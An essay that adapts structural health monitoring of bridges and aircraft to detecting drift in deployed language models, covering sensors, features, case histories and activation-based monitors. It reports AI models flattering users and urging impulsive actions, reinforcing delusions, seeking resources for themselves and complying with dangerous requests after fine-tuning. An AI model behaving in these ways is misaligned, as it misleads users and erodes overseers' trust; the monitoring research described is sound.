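# Adapting structural health monitoring methods to detect drift in deployed AI systems

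## How engineers infer hidden damage from vibration and strain

Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses permanently installed sensors to detect damage in a structure while it stays in service. Engineers apply it to bridges, aircraft, offshore platforms and machines. The damage they look for is usually hidden, such as a fatigue crack inside a weld or layers separating within a composite wing. The sensors record vibration and strain, and engineers infer the structure's condition from the recordings.

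Developers of AI models face a similar problem. A model's behaviour can change when its developer trains it further or alters the way it runs, and a few sample conversations may not reveal the change. Any such change from an earlier reference state is usually called drift, whether or not it is harmful. Hardly anyone has explicitly applied SHM to language models, so most of the connections between the two fields are inferred. The engineering side is better established, with about fifty years of work that includes approaches that succeeded in the laboratory and then failed on real structures.

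### Stiffness, mass and frequency

In structural health monitoring, damage means a change in a system that harms its present or future performance. *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025) sets out the hypothesis that damage alters a structure's stiffness, mass or rate of energy loss, which changes how the structure moves under load. Engineers therefore treat a change in the measured motion as evidence of damage, much as railway workers did when they tapped wheels with a hammer and listened for a false note. A fatigue crack, for example, makes the metal around it more flexible, which lowers the frequency at which the structure vibrates. If the crack's faces rub together, they also turn motion into heat, and vibrations die away faster.

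A weight on a spring is the simplest case. When it vibrates freely, it does so at its natural frequency:

f = (1/2π)√(k/m)

Here k is the stiffness of the spring in newtons per metre, m is the mass in kilograms and f is the frequency in cycles per second (hertz). A mass of 1,000 kg on a spring of 247,000 N/m vibrates at 2.50 Hz. If damage reduces the stiffness by 10%, the frequency is multiplied by √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so it drops by about 5%, to 2.37 Hz. For small changes, the percentage drop in frequency is about half the percentage loss of stiffness. A 1% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by only 0.5%, so engineers must detect very small shifts to catch damage early. Adding 10% to the mass with the spring undamaged lowers the frequency by 4.7%, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a 10% loss of stiffness.

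A bridge has many natural frequencies, each with its own mode shape, the pattern in which the deck bends or twists at that frequency. Accelerometers on the deck record its motion under traffic and wind. A Fourier transform splits the record into its component frequencies, and the natural frequencies usually stand out as peaks. The lower natural frequencies depend on the stiffness of the whole structure, so a crack in one girder may hardly change them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2004 survey, *A Review of Structural Health Monitoring Literature*, says the most fundamental challenge in the field is that damage is local, while the low-frequency vibration engineers normally measure is global. According to Farrar and colleagues, damage usually has to be severe enough to reroute the load through the structure before the low frequencies shift much. Researchers in the 1990s disagreed about how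 small a flaw vibration could reveal, and much of the evidence on both sides came from particular structures, with nobody having shown that it held in general.

### What a strain gauge adds

Strain is the change in a material's length divided by its original length. A one-metre bar that stretches by a thousandth of a millimetre has a strain of one part in a million, or one microstrain. The traditional strain gauge is a thin metal foil that engineers glue to the surface; its electrical resistance rises as it stretches. Newer gauges use optical fibres and measure how stretching changes the light that comes back.

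A crack disturbs the strain beside it far more than it disturbs the vibration of the whole bridge. *The use of strain gauges in vibration-based damage detection* attributes the wide use of strain in monitoring systems to this higher sensitivity to local damage. But by Saint-Venant's principle, a discontinuity affects the strain field only nearby, so a gauge some metres from the crack may record nothing unusual. Farrar and colleagues point out that this sets a minimum on the number and density of sensors a structure needs.

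Long optical fibres partly solve this problem. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes work by Yamaura and colleagues (1999) with a technique that can measure strain along 20 km of fibre. Its spatial resolution in their tests was 2 m, too coarse to measure strain in a small area, so they looped the fibre back and forth, which let it detect the strain from a simulated crack in an acrylic plate. Engineers who don't know where cracks tend to start, and therefore where to put gauges, have to rely on vibration, which will miss small damage.

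### From physics models to statistics

Through the 1990s, most researchers tried to infer damage from measurements using a physics model. Farrar and colleagues illustrate the method with a highway bridge. Engineers measured its vibration at 26 points and built a finite-element model, a computer model that divides a structure into many small pieces of known mechanics. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the measurements. Then they cut into a girder with a torch, measured again and readjusted the model. The difference between the two versions gave the location and extent of the cut. The method was harder to apply to bridges in ordinary use. The model had about 10,000 possible movements, but only 26 were measured, and adjusting it was an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data did not determine one stable answer. The torch cut was too wide to close under load, whereas a real fatigue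 crack opens and closes, and most of the methods assumed a structure without such behaviour. On another bridge, the sun warmed one side in the morning and the other in the afternoon, which changed the bridge's mode shape within a day and left no obvious choice of which shape the model should match. Fitting the model also took a lot of expert labour. Around 2000, a number of researchers turned to statistical pattern recognition, which uses data to establish how measurements normally vary and then tests whether new ones fit. It needs no model of the mechanics and accounts for uncertainty from the start.

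Farrar and Worden took part in the shift to statistical methods, and they describe their history of it as a personal one. Still, an earlier finding by Los Alamos National Laboratory supports their account. Almost none of the hundreds of studies in its previous survey had used statistics to check whether the changes they reported were significant. The scarcity of data from damaged structures later limited the statistical methods. Population-based monitoring is a recent attempt to address this by using data from similar structures.

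### The four steps

*A Statistical Pattern Recognition Paradigm for Vibration-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (Sohn and Farrar, 2000) divides the work into four steps, which the field has largely kept.

1. Operational evaluation. Before choosing a sensor, the engineer settles why the structure is worth monitoring, what counts as damage to it, under what conditions it operates, and what limits those conditions place on collecting data.
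2. Data acquisition. This covers the type, number and position of the sensors, and how often they record. After an earthquake, one set of readings to compare with an earlier set may be enough. Slow crack growth calls for almost continuous recording.
3. Feature extraction. A feature is a quantity computed from the raw measurements and chosen because damage changes it, such as a natural frequency. Engineers try to keep the number of features small, because each additional one increases the amount of data they need to learn how the features normally vary.
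4. Statistical modelling. The engineer decides whether new values of the features differ from the normal ones by more than chance would explain. Where examples of damage exist, an algorithm can learn to recognize them (supervised learning). Where they do not, it can only flag measurements that fail to fit the baseline, the record of the structure in a state accepted as normal. That second approach is novelty detection, a form of unsupervised learning.

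Sohn and Farrar tried the procedure on a concrete bridge column that a test rig damaged in stages. They used vibration readings from the intact column to fit a simple model that predicts each reading from the ones just before it. Their feature was the model's prediction error, since a model of the healthy column should predict a damaged column's vibration badly. They then set limits that should contain 99% of the values from a healthy column, so about 20 of 2,046 values should fall outside by chance. For the intact column, 13 did. At each of the five damage levels, too many values fell outside the limits to be explained by chance.

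The result is clean, but the column was in a laboratory, and Sohn and Farrar draw a narrow conclusion from this kind of evidence. Many values outside the limits show that the system has changed, but the cause could be a change in operating conditions rather than damage. In AI monitoring terms, the chart detects drift without establishing whether it is harmful.

### The damage ladder

An alarm answers only the first of the questions an owner will ask. Los Alamos National Laboratory, building on a scheme that Rytter proposed in 1993, lists five:

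1. Is there damage?
2. Where is it?
3. What kind is it?
4. How severe is it?
5. How much useful life remains?

Barthorpe notes in a 2010 thesis that success on one rung depends largely on success on the rungs below. Higher rungs also require more data. To recognize a type of damage, an algorithm needs measurements from structures that have it, and owners of expensive structures seldom have any. Estimating severity requires measurements at several levels of damage or a physical model. For the last rung, predicting remaining life, an engineer has to know how the damage grows and what loads the structure will meet. Barthorpe considers this beyond any method that works from data alone.

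Sources disagree about whether the second rung, locating damage, requires examples of damage. According to the Los Alamos survey, an engineer can locate damage without them. Barthorpe reports a broad consensus that methods without examples can only detect damage, and Farrar and colleagues likewise say that location requires labelled examples. The answer probably depends on the sensors. If one gauge out of fifty departs from its baseline, its position is a clue to where the damage is, whereas a drop in one natural frequency of the whole bridge gives very little information about location.

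### Seven axioms, or three

In 2007 Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park tried to condense the field's experience into seven axioms, partly to spare newcomers its enormous literature. UC San Diego, which has a research group in the field, reproduces them on its website. In paraphrase:

1. All materials contain flaws from the start.
2. To assess damage, one has to compare two states of the system.
3. Detecting and locating damage is possible without examples of damage; identifying its type and severity generally is not.
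4. Sensors cannot measure damage. Signal processing and statistics have to turn their readings into information about damage. And unless the features are well chosen, a measurement that responds more to damage will also respond more to changes in operating conditions.
5. The sizes and timescales on which damage begins and grows determine what the sensing system must be able to do.
6. An algorithm's sensitivity to damage trades off against its ability to reject noise.
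7. The size of damage that vibration can reveal is inversely proportional to the frequency range of the excitation, so finding small damage takes high frequencies.

The second, fourth and sixth matter most for what follows. An accelerometer measures acceleration and a strain gauge measures strain. Engineers infer damage by comparing these measurements with others, using a chosen tolerance for error.

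In *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*, a 2024 preprint since published in a journal, Dixit argues that three axioms are enough. In Dixit's view, the existing third axiom cannot be an axiom if it needs the word "generally", the statement that sensors cannot measure damage follows from the definition of a sensor, and the fifth axiom is design advice. Dixit's three axioms are that perfect materials exist only in theory and real ones take less energy to damage, that any assessment of damage depends on how one defines the system's performance, and that a measurement more sensitive to damage is also more sensitive to the operating conditions that affect it.

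Dixit mainly disputes the second axiom. A shopper can reject a bad tomato without having seen it when it was good, and a railway inspector can condemn a rail by its sound without a recording of that rail when new. Dixit also cites a published method that finds separated layers in composite beams using data from the damaged beam alone. Worden and colleagues had anticipated this kind of case and argued that such methods contain an implicit baseline, such as the textbook equation for how an intact beam bends. Dixit answers that general knowledge of how beams behave is not a state of the particular beam being tested.

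Dixit seems to be right about the wording. The practical difference is smaller, since the inspector still compares the sound with something, and Dixit allows that Worden and colleagues may have meant the same thing. One of Dixit's counter-examples also describes the damaged structure's vibration in terms of the undamaged structure's mode shapes, which someone must first measure or calculate. The distinction is still useful for AI, because a developer can judge a model's answer harmful against a written standard alone, but needs the earlier version, or at least a record of how it behaved, to say that the model has drifted.

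The objection to the sixth axiom is less convincing. Dixit finds the axiom contradictory because an algorithm more sensitive to damage must already be good at rejecting noise. That is true if a better feature separates damage from noise more cleanly. But an engineer can also keep the same feature and lower the alarm threshold, which catches smaller damage but causes more false alarms. Noise limits detection in either case. In an example from Worden and colleagues, as Dixit reports it, the algorithm could detect a 5% loss of stiffness when the noise was 2% of the signal, but only a 30% loss when the noise was 10%.

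Some of the researchers who proposed the original axioms have since discussed another, that damage increases the complexity of a system. In *Applying the Concept of Complexity to Structural Health Monitoring*, Worden, Dervilis and Farrar (2019) test several measures of entropy on a simulated structure with growing damage. They did this partly because they were dissatisfied with the third of the four steps, in which engineers choose nearly all features by judgement and experience and make little effort to check them against what is known about how damage develops in a material.

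### The corresponding parts of an AI model

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into further text through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, so they differ from one prompt to the next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset.

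Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may give malicious advice on unrelated topics. Someone who tested the model only on programming would miss most of the harm.

A drifting AI system resembles a cracked bridge in that the damage is inside the system and the people responsible can measure only its effects. Prompts correspond roughly to the load, activations and answers to the response, and the weights to the material that has changed. Nobody has shown a deeper correspondence, and this one breaks down in at least two places.

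Damage inside a steel girder is hidden because engineers cannot see it. Developers can read every weight and activation in an AI model exactly, but no one can yet interpret billions of weights well enough to tell in general whether the model will deceive its users. There is also no known law, comparable to f = (1/2π)√(k/m), for how far a given amount of harm should move a given activation. A monitor for AI would therefore have to start roughly where SHM arrived around 2000, with statistics but no physics of the underlying system.

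The second difference, which favours AI, is that a developer who has kept a checkpoint can run the old model at any time, on any prompt, whereas an engineer cannot return an old bridge to its original condition and measure it again. Examples of damage are also much cheaper to produce in AI. Farrar and colleagues call it financially inconceivable to damage copies of an aircraft in several ways just to collect training data, but a developer can copy a model, fine-tune the copy on harmful examples and measure what changes for the price of some computing time.

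## Deciding which changes in an AI system count as damage

In operational evaluation, engineers establish why they are monitoring, what counts as damage, the operating conditions and the limits on data. Los Alamos National Laboratory points out that laboratory researchers can usually skip defining damage because they cause it themselves. For a structure in service, engineers have to specify what kind and amount of damage they are looking for before they can choose a method.

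Cawley's 1997 work on pipelines, which the same survey describes, addresses all four points. The motive was cost, because oil and chemical pipes corrode under their insulation and stripping it off to look is prohibitively expensive. Cawley defined damage as corrosion of a certain size relative to the pipe's diameter and wall thickness. The operating conditions ruled out natural frequencies as a feature. In a calculation for a beam fixed at one end, a crack 2% of the way through the beam changed the frequency 40 times less than a 2% increase in the beam's length did, so thermal expansion could easily hide a crack. The insulation also limited data collection. Cawley therefore used Lamb waves, which travel along the pipe wall, and recorded only the short interval before the first echo from the end of the pipe. Any earlier echo suggests damage, and conditions at the ends have little effect on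 the measurement.

The reason for monitoring also affects which errors the owner can tolerate. Bartelds argued in 1997 that the case for monitoring aircraft was cheaper inspection, not safety, because certification already guaranteed very high reliability. A monitor installed to save inspections has little value if it repeatedly grounds undamaged aircraft.

### Degradation and misalignment

No AI developer appears to have published an operational evaluation in this sense, so the answers for a language model have to come from incidents that developers and outside researchers have described. The reasons for monitoring a general assistant such as ChatGPT are partly commercial and partly about safety. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the company withdrew a faulty update in April 2025, and many of them asked it for personal advice.

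Damage is harder to define for an AI model than for a bridge, because a model can get worse in two ways. Degradation means that it becomes worse at its task: it gives wrong answers, writes broken code or loses track of what it was doing. Misalignment means that it does the wrong thing competently, such as fluently encouraging a user's bad decision. Bridges only degrade, so SHM offers no definition of misalignment, and the developer has to supply a written standard of behaviour.

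The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best documented case of misalignment that got past quality checks, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

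Before release, OpenAI evaluated the update on mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and the results looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive evaluation and A/B test results.

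A quality metric can miss this kind of change. A model can solve as many mathematics problems as before while praising a user's plan to quit a job in a rage. User ratings can record this harm as an improvement, because people tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement. OpenAI had also added those ratings as a reward signal in training, and it believes that this helped to cause the sycophancy. Training and testing therefore shared a bias, which is like calibrating a strain gauge against a second gauge with the same fault.

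### What can change when the weights do not

Steel fatigues under use. Each lorry that crosses a bridge can lengthen a crack slightly, so the bridge's age and traffic are evidence about its condition. A language model's weights do not change when it processes prompts, however many it receives. This is the main difference between the two kinds of system, and it means there is no reason to expect a model to wear gradually with use.

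*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and found notable changes from March to April and from June to July, with little change in between. On one reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. These changes probably occurred because OpenAI had released new versions.

Los Alamos National Laboratory distinguishes damage that accumulates, such as fatigue and corrosion, from damage caused by discrete events, which can be scheduled (an aircraft landing) or unscheduled (an earthquake). Most changes to a deployed model are discrete events, because something has to change the weights, the computation the servers perform with them, or the inputs. A new release is scheduled, at least for the developer, while a software fault is unscheduled.

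| Source of change | What changes | Signals that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| New version under an old name | Usually the weights | Answers to fixed test prompts; for the developer, also weights and activations |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Weights | Test prompts on subjects outside the fine-tuning data; activations |
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save money) | Weights, through rounding, and often the computation | Differences from the full-precision model on the same prompts |
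| Serving bug | Usually the computation | Disagreement between servers on the same prompt; corrupted text |
| Edited system prompt, tool or setting | Inputs, or the amount of computation | A log of edits; test prompts sent through the finished product |
| Accumulated memory or a long conversation | Inputs | Scores for each turn; the same test prompt with and without the history |
| New mix of users | Inputs | Statistics of incoming prompts, while answers to test prompts hold steady |

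Most of the pairings in the last column are inferences from how these systems work, and nobody has tested them as a set, but they suggest an order for diagnosis. A developer can first send a fixed test prompt straight to the model, with the same settings each time. The input cannot have changed, so a lasting change in the answers points to the weights or the computation. Next, the developer can send the same prompt through the finished product, where the answers will also reflect any edits to the system prompt. Finally, the developer can examine real traffic, which is the only source that reflects users' saved memories and changes in the mix of users. A single answer proves little in any of these tests, because models generate text partly at random.

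### New versions and fine-tuning

The best-known early measurements come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long obsolete, but the results are still useful for defining damage. One test had the models classify 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, as prime or not prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

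The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on such a test. In March, an instruction in the prompt to think step by step had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June the instruction made no difference. The model had stopped working through the problem, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. Without the step-by-step instruction, the measured drop would have been less than nine points, so most of the drop came from the model ignoring it.

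In a second test, Chen and colleagues submitted the models' code directly to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the judge could not run. When they kept only the code, 70% of the June programs passed. The change was serious damage for a company whose software ran the output directly, but an improvement for a person reading the code in a chat window. Engineers define damage for a particular structure in a particular use because they can't identify it from measurements alone.

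A model can also change without a new name to alert outsiders. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-5. They used OpenAI's API, which lets other programs query a model, and compared their results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run that used the same 14 opening prompts and the same API model name. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin.

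Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the August run used an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, so a difference in set-up could account for some of the gap. But the older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, which makes a change in ChatGPT-5 the more likely explanation. The change was an improvement, so the drift was very large but wasn't damage. An alarm based only on the size of the drift would have treated it as an emergency.

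A safety test result still holds for the version tested, even if the deployed model can differ the next day. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that this possibility makes safety testing practically useless. The remedy is to date the result and repeat the test.

Customers who fine-tune a model know that they have changed the weights, but, as with emergent misalignment, the harm may appear in behavior that has little to do with the subject of the training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them more willing to seek resources for themselves and to comply with dangerous requests. In a preliminary run covering seven aspects of alignment, the overall score did not change, because the shift was concentrated in a few of them.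 Kaplan also cites work by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on entirely benign examples eroded a model's safety training.

### Serving faults and product changes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published accounts of two episodes in which users noticed a decline before the company could explain it. The first involved three separate bugs in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem of that September:

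- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, disturbed the choice of the next word in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

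None of this involved retraining. The first fault had been present at a low level for weeks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the start of degraded Sonnet 4 responses to 5 August, with the impact growing from 29 August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company's internal checks did not catch the problems at first, and it identified them only after numerous user reports.

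Part of the reason is that the faults were intermittent and overlapped. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Averages would also have hidden much of the effect. If a fault lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on 16% of requests, overall accuracy drops by 1.6 points, and by much less in hours when the fault affects fewer requests. Anthropic responded in part by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them in more places.

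Mike Hearn, commenting on the postmortem, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of software at a time, and by the plan to rely on evaluations instead. His criticism is fair, because when the weights are supposed to be identical on every platform, a developer can run the same prompt on each one and compare the resulting numbers directly, without judging whether the answers are good.

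The second episode, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, a programming tool built around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traces the complaints to three changes, but this time the faults were in the tool and the API was unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before answering, from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Whether it was damage depends on how much speed is worth relative to intelligence, and someone has to decide that before a monitor can flag such a change as damage.

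On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug changed the model's inputs but not how the model processed them, so a test prompt sent directly to the model would have produced a normal response.

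The last change, on 16 April, was a new line in the system prompt limiting the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. It withdrew the line on 20 April.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives three reasons why the checks failed: staff used different builds from the public one, the deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and the evaluations were too narrow to catch a 3% loss. An engineer would recognize all three as gaps in the operational evaluation, because Anthropic's test conditions differed from its users' conditions.

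### Memory, long conversations and new users

Stored memory is the closest equivalent to fatigue in a language model, because it grows with use. The weights stay the same, but if an assistant keeps notes between sessions, its input changes from month to month. OpenAI reported that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a more general version of the worry in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* They hypothesise that an aligned system will usually become misaligned after enough modifications to its weights or memory, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with the same imperfect tests, because each round of correction removes only the misalignment that the tests can detect and the rest accumulates. The evidence they cite is mixed. One group found that AI agents' goals drifted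 as the agents ran, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received no training in honesty or harmlessness, still reasons in a mostly benign way. Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for the agents they had seen and leave it open for more capable ones.

An AI system's behaviour can change within a single conversation. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred a troubled user to outside help over 20 turns. The totals were similar, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A monitor that recorded only the average would miss this difference, which matters because a user whose delusion is deepening probably needs the referral late in the conversation.

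A new mix of users can lower performance even when the model and everything around it stay the same. Medicine has the longest experience of this, mostly with models that predict a patient's risk. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three kinds of shift. The patients may change, for example from old to young. The disease may become more common. For example, a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis will tend to underestimate the risk in one where 20% do. Or the correct answer may change because doctors have adopted new guidelines.

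That third kind does not fit anywhere in the table, since the weights, the computation and the inputs can all be the same as before. The model has not drifted, yet it now gives wrong advice, and comparing it with its own baseline would not reveal this. Guan and colleagues also describe seven models for predicting kidney injury over nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as ever, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the injury occurred, which a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed.

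### Limits on measurement

Engineers rarely get the measurements they want. In *Condition/Damage Monitoring Methodologies*, Farrar and Sohn (2001) mention a 20-storey hotel with 13 sensors and explain that, with so few, several damage histories can fit the same readings. They also complain that owners install earthquake instruments without a specific plan for analysing the data.

Outside researchers studying a commercial model are worse off than the engineers at the hotel. They cannot see its weights or activations, and the version they can test most easily may not be the one people use. Kirgis and colleagues compared OpenAI's API with the chat window, using model names that OpenAI provides for this purpose. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat window. Research assistants had to copy and paste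 every message in the chat window, so the whole study came to 56 conversations.

Developers can measure far more, but privacy limits how freely they can read users' conversations, and each test covers only the settings it was run with. One of Kaplan's models showed almost no effect of its harmful training when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful training data rose. The reasoning setting should therefore be treated as an operating condition, and a customer who turns it down to save money may be using the model in a state its developer never tested.

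Logs from real work partly get around these limits. During the Claude Code episode, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which the model reads a file, edits one or runs a command. InfoQ reports that the model had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified. Laurenzo found the symptoms without access to the model's internals.

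## Choosing signals that respond to damage

A good feature changes a lot when there is damage and very little otherwise. Few quantities do both, and some of the easiest to measure, such as natural frequencies, do neither well. Engineers have compared candidate features on real structures for decades, but most comparable tests on AI models date from 2025 and 2026. The parallels between the two fields are again inferences.

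### Frequencies, mode shapes and residuals

For a beam, engineers can calculate how little a local crack changes a natural frequency. When the beam bends as it vibrates, the square of its frequency is proportional to a sum along its length:

f² ∝ ∫ EI(x) κ(x)² dx

Here EI is the beam's resistance to bending at position x, κ is its curvature there, and the mass and the size of the motion are held fixed. If a crack removes 20% of the stiffness over a short stretch that contributes 1% of the sum, the sum falls by 0.2% and the frequency by only 0.1%, from 2.50 Hz to 2.4975 Hz.

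At the crack, the same bending moment acts on a stretch with 80% of its former stiffness, so the curvature there rises by 25%. An ordinary mode shape, which describes how far each point moves, shows little of this increase because displacement is curvature integrated twice along the beam, which smooths out a local bump. A strain mode shape, the pattern of strain along the structure at one natural frequency, keeps nearly all of the increase because strain at the surface is proportional to curvature. In the simulations of local damage in *Dynamic Method of Neutral Axis Position Determination and Damage Identification*, the strain mode changed more than any other feature tested, and the frequency hardly changed.

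If warm weather softens the whole beam by 1%, the frequency drops by 0.5%, five times the effect of the crack. The strain mode shape stays the same because every part of the beam softens by the same fraction.

Engineers can also skip the modes altogether and use the residuals of a time-series model, as Sohn and Farrar did with their concrete column. The model has the form

x(t) = a₁x(t−1) + a₂x(t−2) + … + aₚx(t−p) + e(t)

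where e(t) is the residual. This method takes little expert labour and works with a single sensor. But heavier traffic or a different wind can also increase the error.

### How close a strain sensor has to be

A strain gauge has to be near the damage to detect it. Saint-Venant's principle states that the effect of a local disturbance fades over a distance comparable to its size if the disturbance leaves the total force and moment unchanged. A small crack in a girder roughly meets this condition, because the girder still carries the same load and the stress flows around the crack.

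Güemes, Fernández-López and colleagues (*Structural Health Monitoring in Composite Structures by Fiber-Optic Sensors*, 2018) dropped a weight on a carbon-fibre panel with an optical fibre inside it. The impact separated the layers over 25 mm, and the fibre recorded a strain of up to 300 microstrain there, which is easy to detect. They report that the strain does not change at all a few centimetres from such damage. Missing the damage matters because an impact that leaves no visible mark can halve the panel's strength in compression.

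*Detection of Steel Fatigue Cracks with Strain Sensing Sheets* (Yao and Glisic, 2015) describes similar behaviour in a concrete footbridge at Princeton University. A crack less than 0.1 mm wide opened across two embedded sensors, and both recorded it clearly. A third sensor less than a metre away recorded a change only about as large as those caused by temperature.

If a gauge can detect a crack up to 5 cm away, a 30 m girder needs about 300 gauges to cover a single line along it. Owners rarely pay for that, so engineers place sensors densely where damage is likely. Güemes and colleagues suggest the edges of aircraft cargo doors, which loading equipment tends to hit. Elsewhere, engineers look for slight changes in how the whole structure carries load. With 24 sensors on a 13.5 m wind turbine blade, Güemes and colleagues could detect a 100 mm stretch where the glued shells had separated, although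 they consider the smallest damage this method can detect too large. Vibration frequencies are not very sensitive to damage, but they remain attractive because, as *Tendon Anomaly Identification in Prestressed Concrete Beams* points out, the sensors do not have to be at the damage.

### A year on a railway bridge

For a long time, it was unclear whether anyone could measure strain mode shapes on a full-size bridge, where ordinary vibration produces tiny strains. Anastasopoulos, De Roeck and Reynders (2021), in *One-year operational modal analysis of a steel bridge from high-resolution macrostrain monitoring*, tested this on a steel railway bridge with 80 strain sensors along four optical fibres. Every hour for more than a year, their software identified the natural frequencies and strain mode shapes of ten modes from strains typically around a hundredth of a microstrain.

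The frequencies clearly changed with temperature, but the strain mode shapes did not. KU Leuven's abstract *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* adds that frost had an especially strong effect on the frequencies, while only some of the higher strain mode shapes changed, slightly and evenly along the bridge. It also reports that, in a computer model, a local loss of stiffness produced a clear change in strain at the location of the loss. Nobody damaged the bridge itself, so the measurements there show that strain mode shapes withstand temperature changes, but not that they reveal damage.

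During the year, engineers refitted the hangers that connect the deck to the arches. This changed the overall stiffness and therefore the frequencies, but the strain mode shapes stayed the same except where the work caused two previously separate modes to interact. A feature that is unaffected by temperature because it does not depend on overall stiffness will probably also miss damage that changes only the overall stiffness, so it makes sense to keep recording the frequencies as well.

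### Signals from a language model

A developer choosing features for a language model has at least six candidates:

| Signal | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation shift | Activations of both versions | One pass over a fixed set of prompts | Whether the change is harmful |
| Trait directions | Activations of both versions | Extracting the directions once per model | Harm unrelated to the chosen traits |
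| Trained probe | Activations and labelled examples | Labelling; very little per answer afterwards | Behaviour unlike the examples |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Activations and an autoencoder for that model | Training the autoencoder | Whatever the autoencoder fails to represent |
| Output probabilities | Word probabilities, which some APIs return | Little more than an ordinary answer | Harm in fluent, predictable text |
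| Scored answers | Permission to send prompts | Generating and judging many answers | Rare behaviour, and internal shifts that the answers hide |

The mean activation shift is the simplest of these signals. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, averages the activations of each, and measures the distance between the two averages. Like a natural frequency, it is a single number that many unrelated things can change.

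Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared this signal with several others in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. For each signal, they trained a small statistical model on some fine-tuning datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers, then tested it on others. The mean shift missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones.

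The distance activations move is a poor guide to damage on its own, because harmless fine-tuning also moves them. Two of the fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. They had moved by different amounts on individual traits such as honesty and harmlessness, so the pattern of change gave information that its overall size did not, as with the railway bridge.

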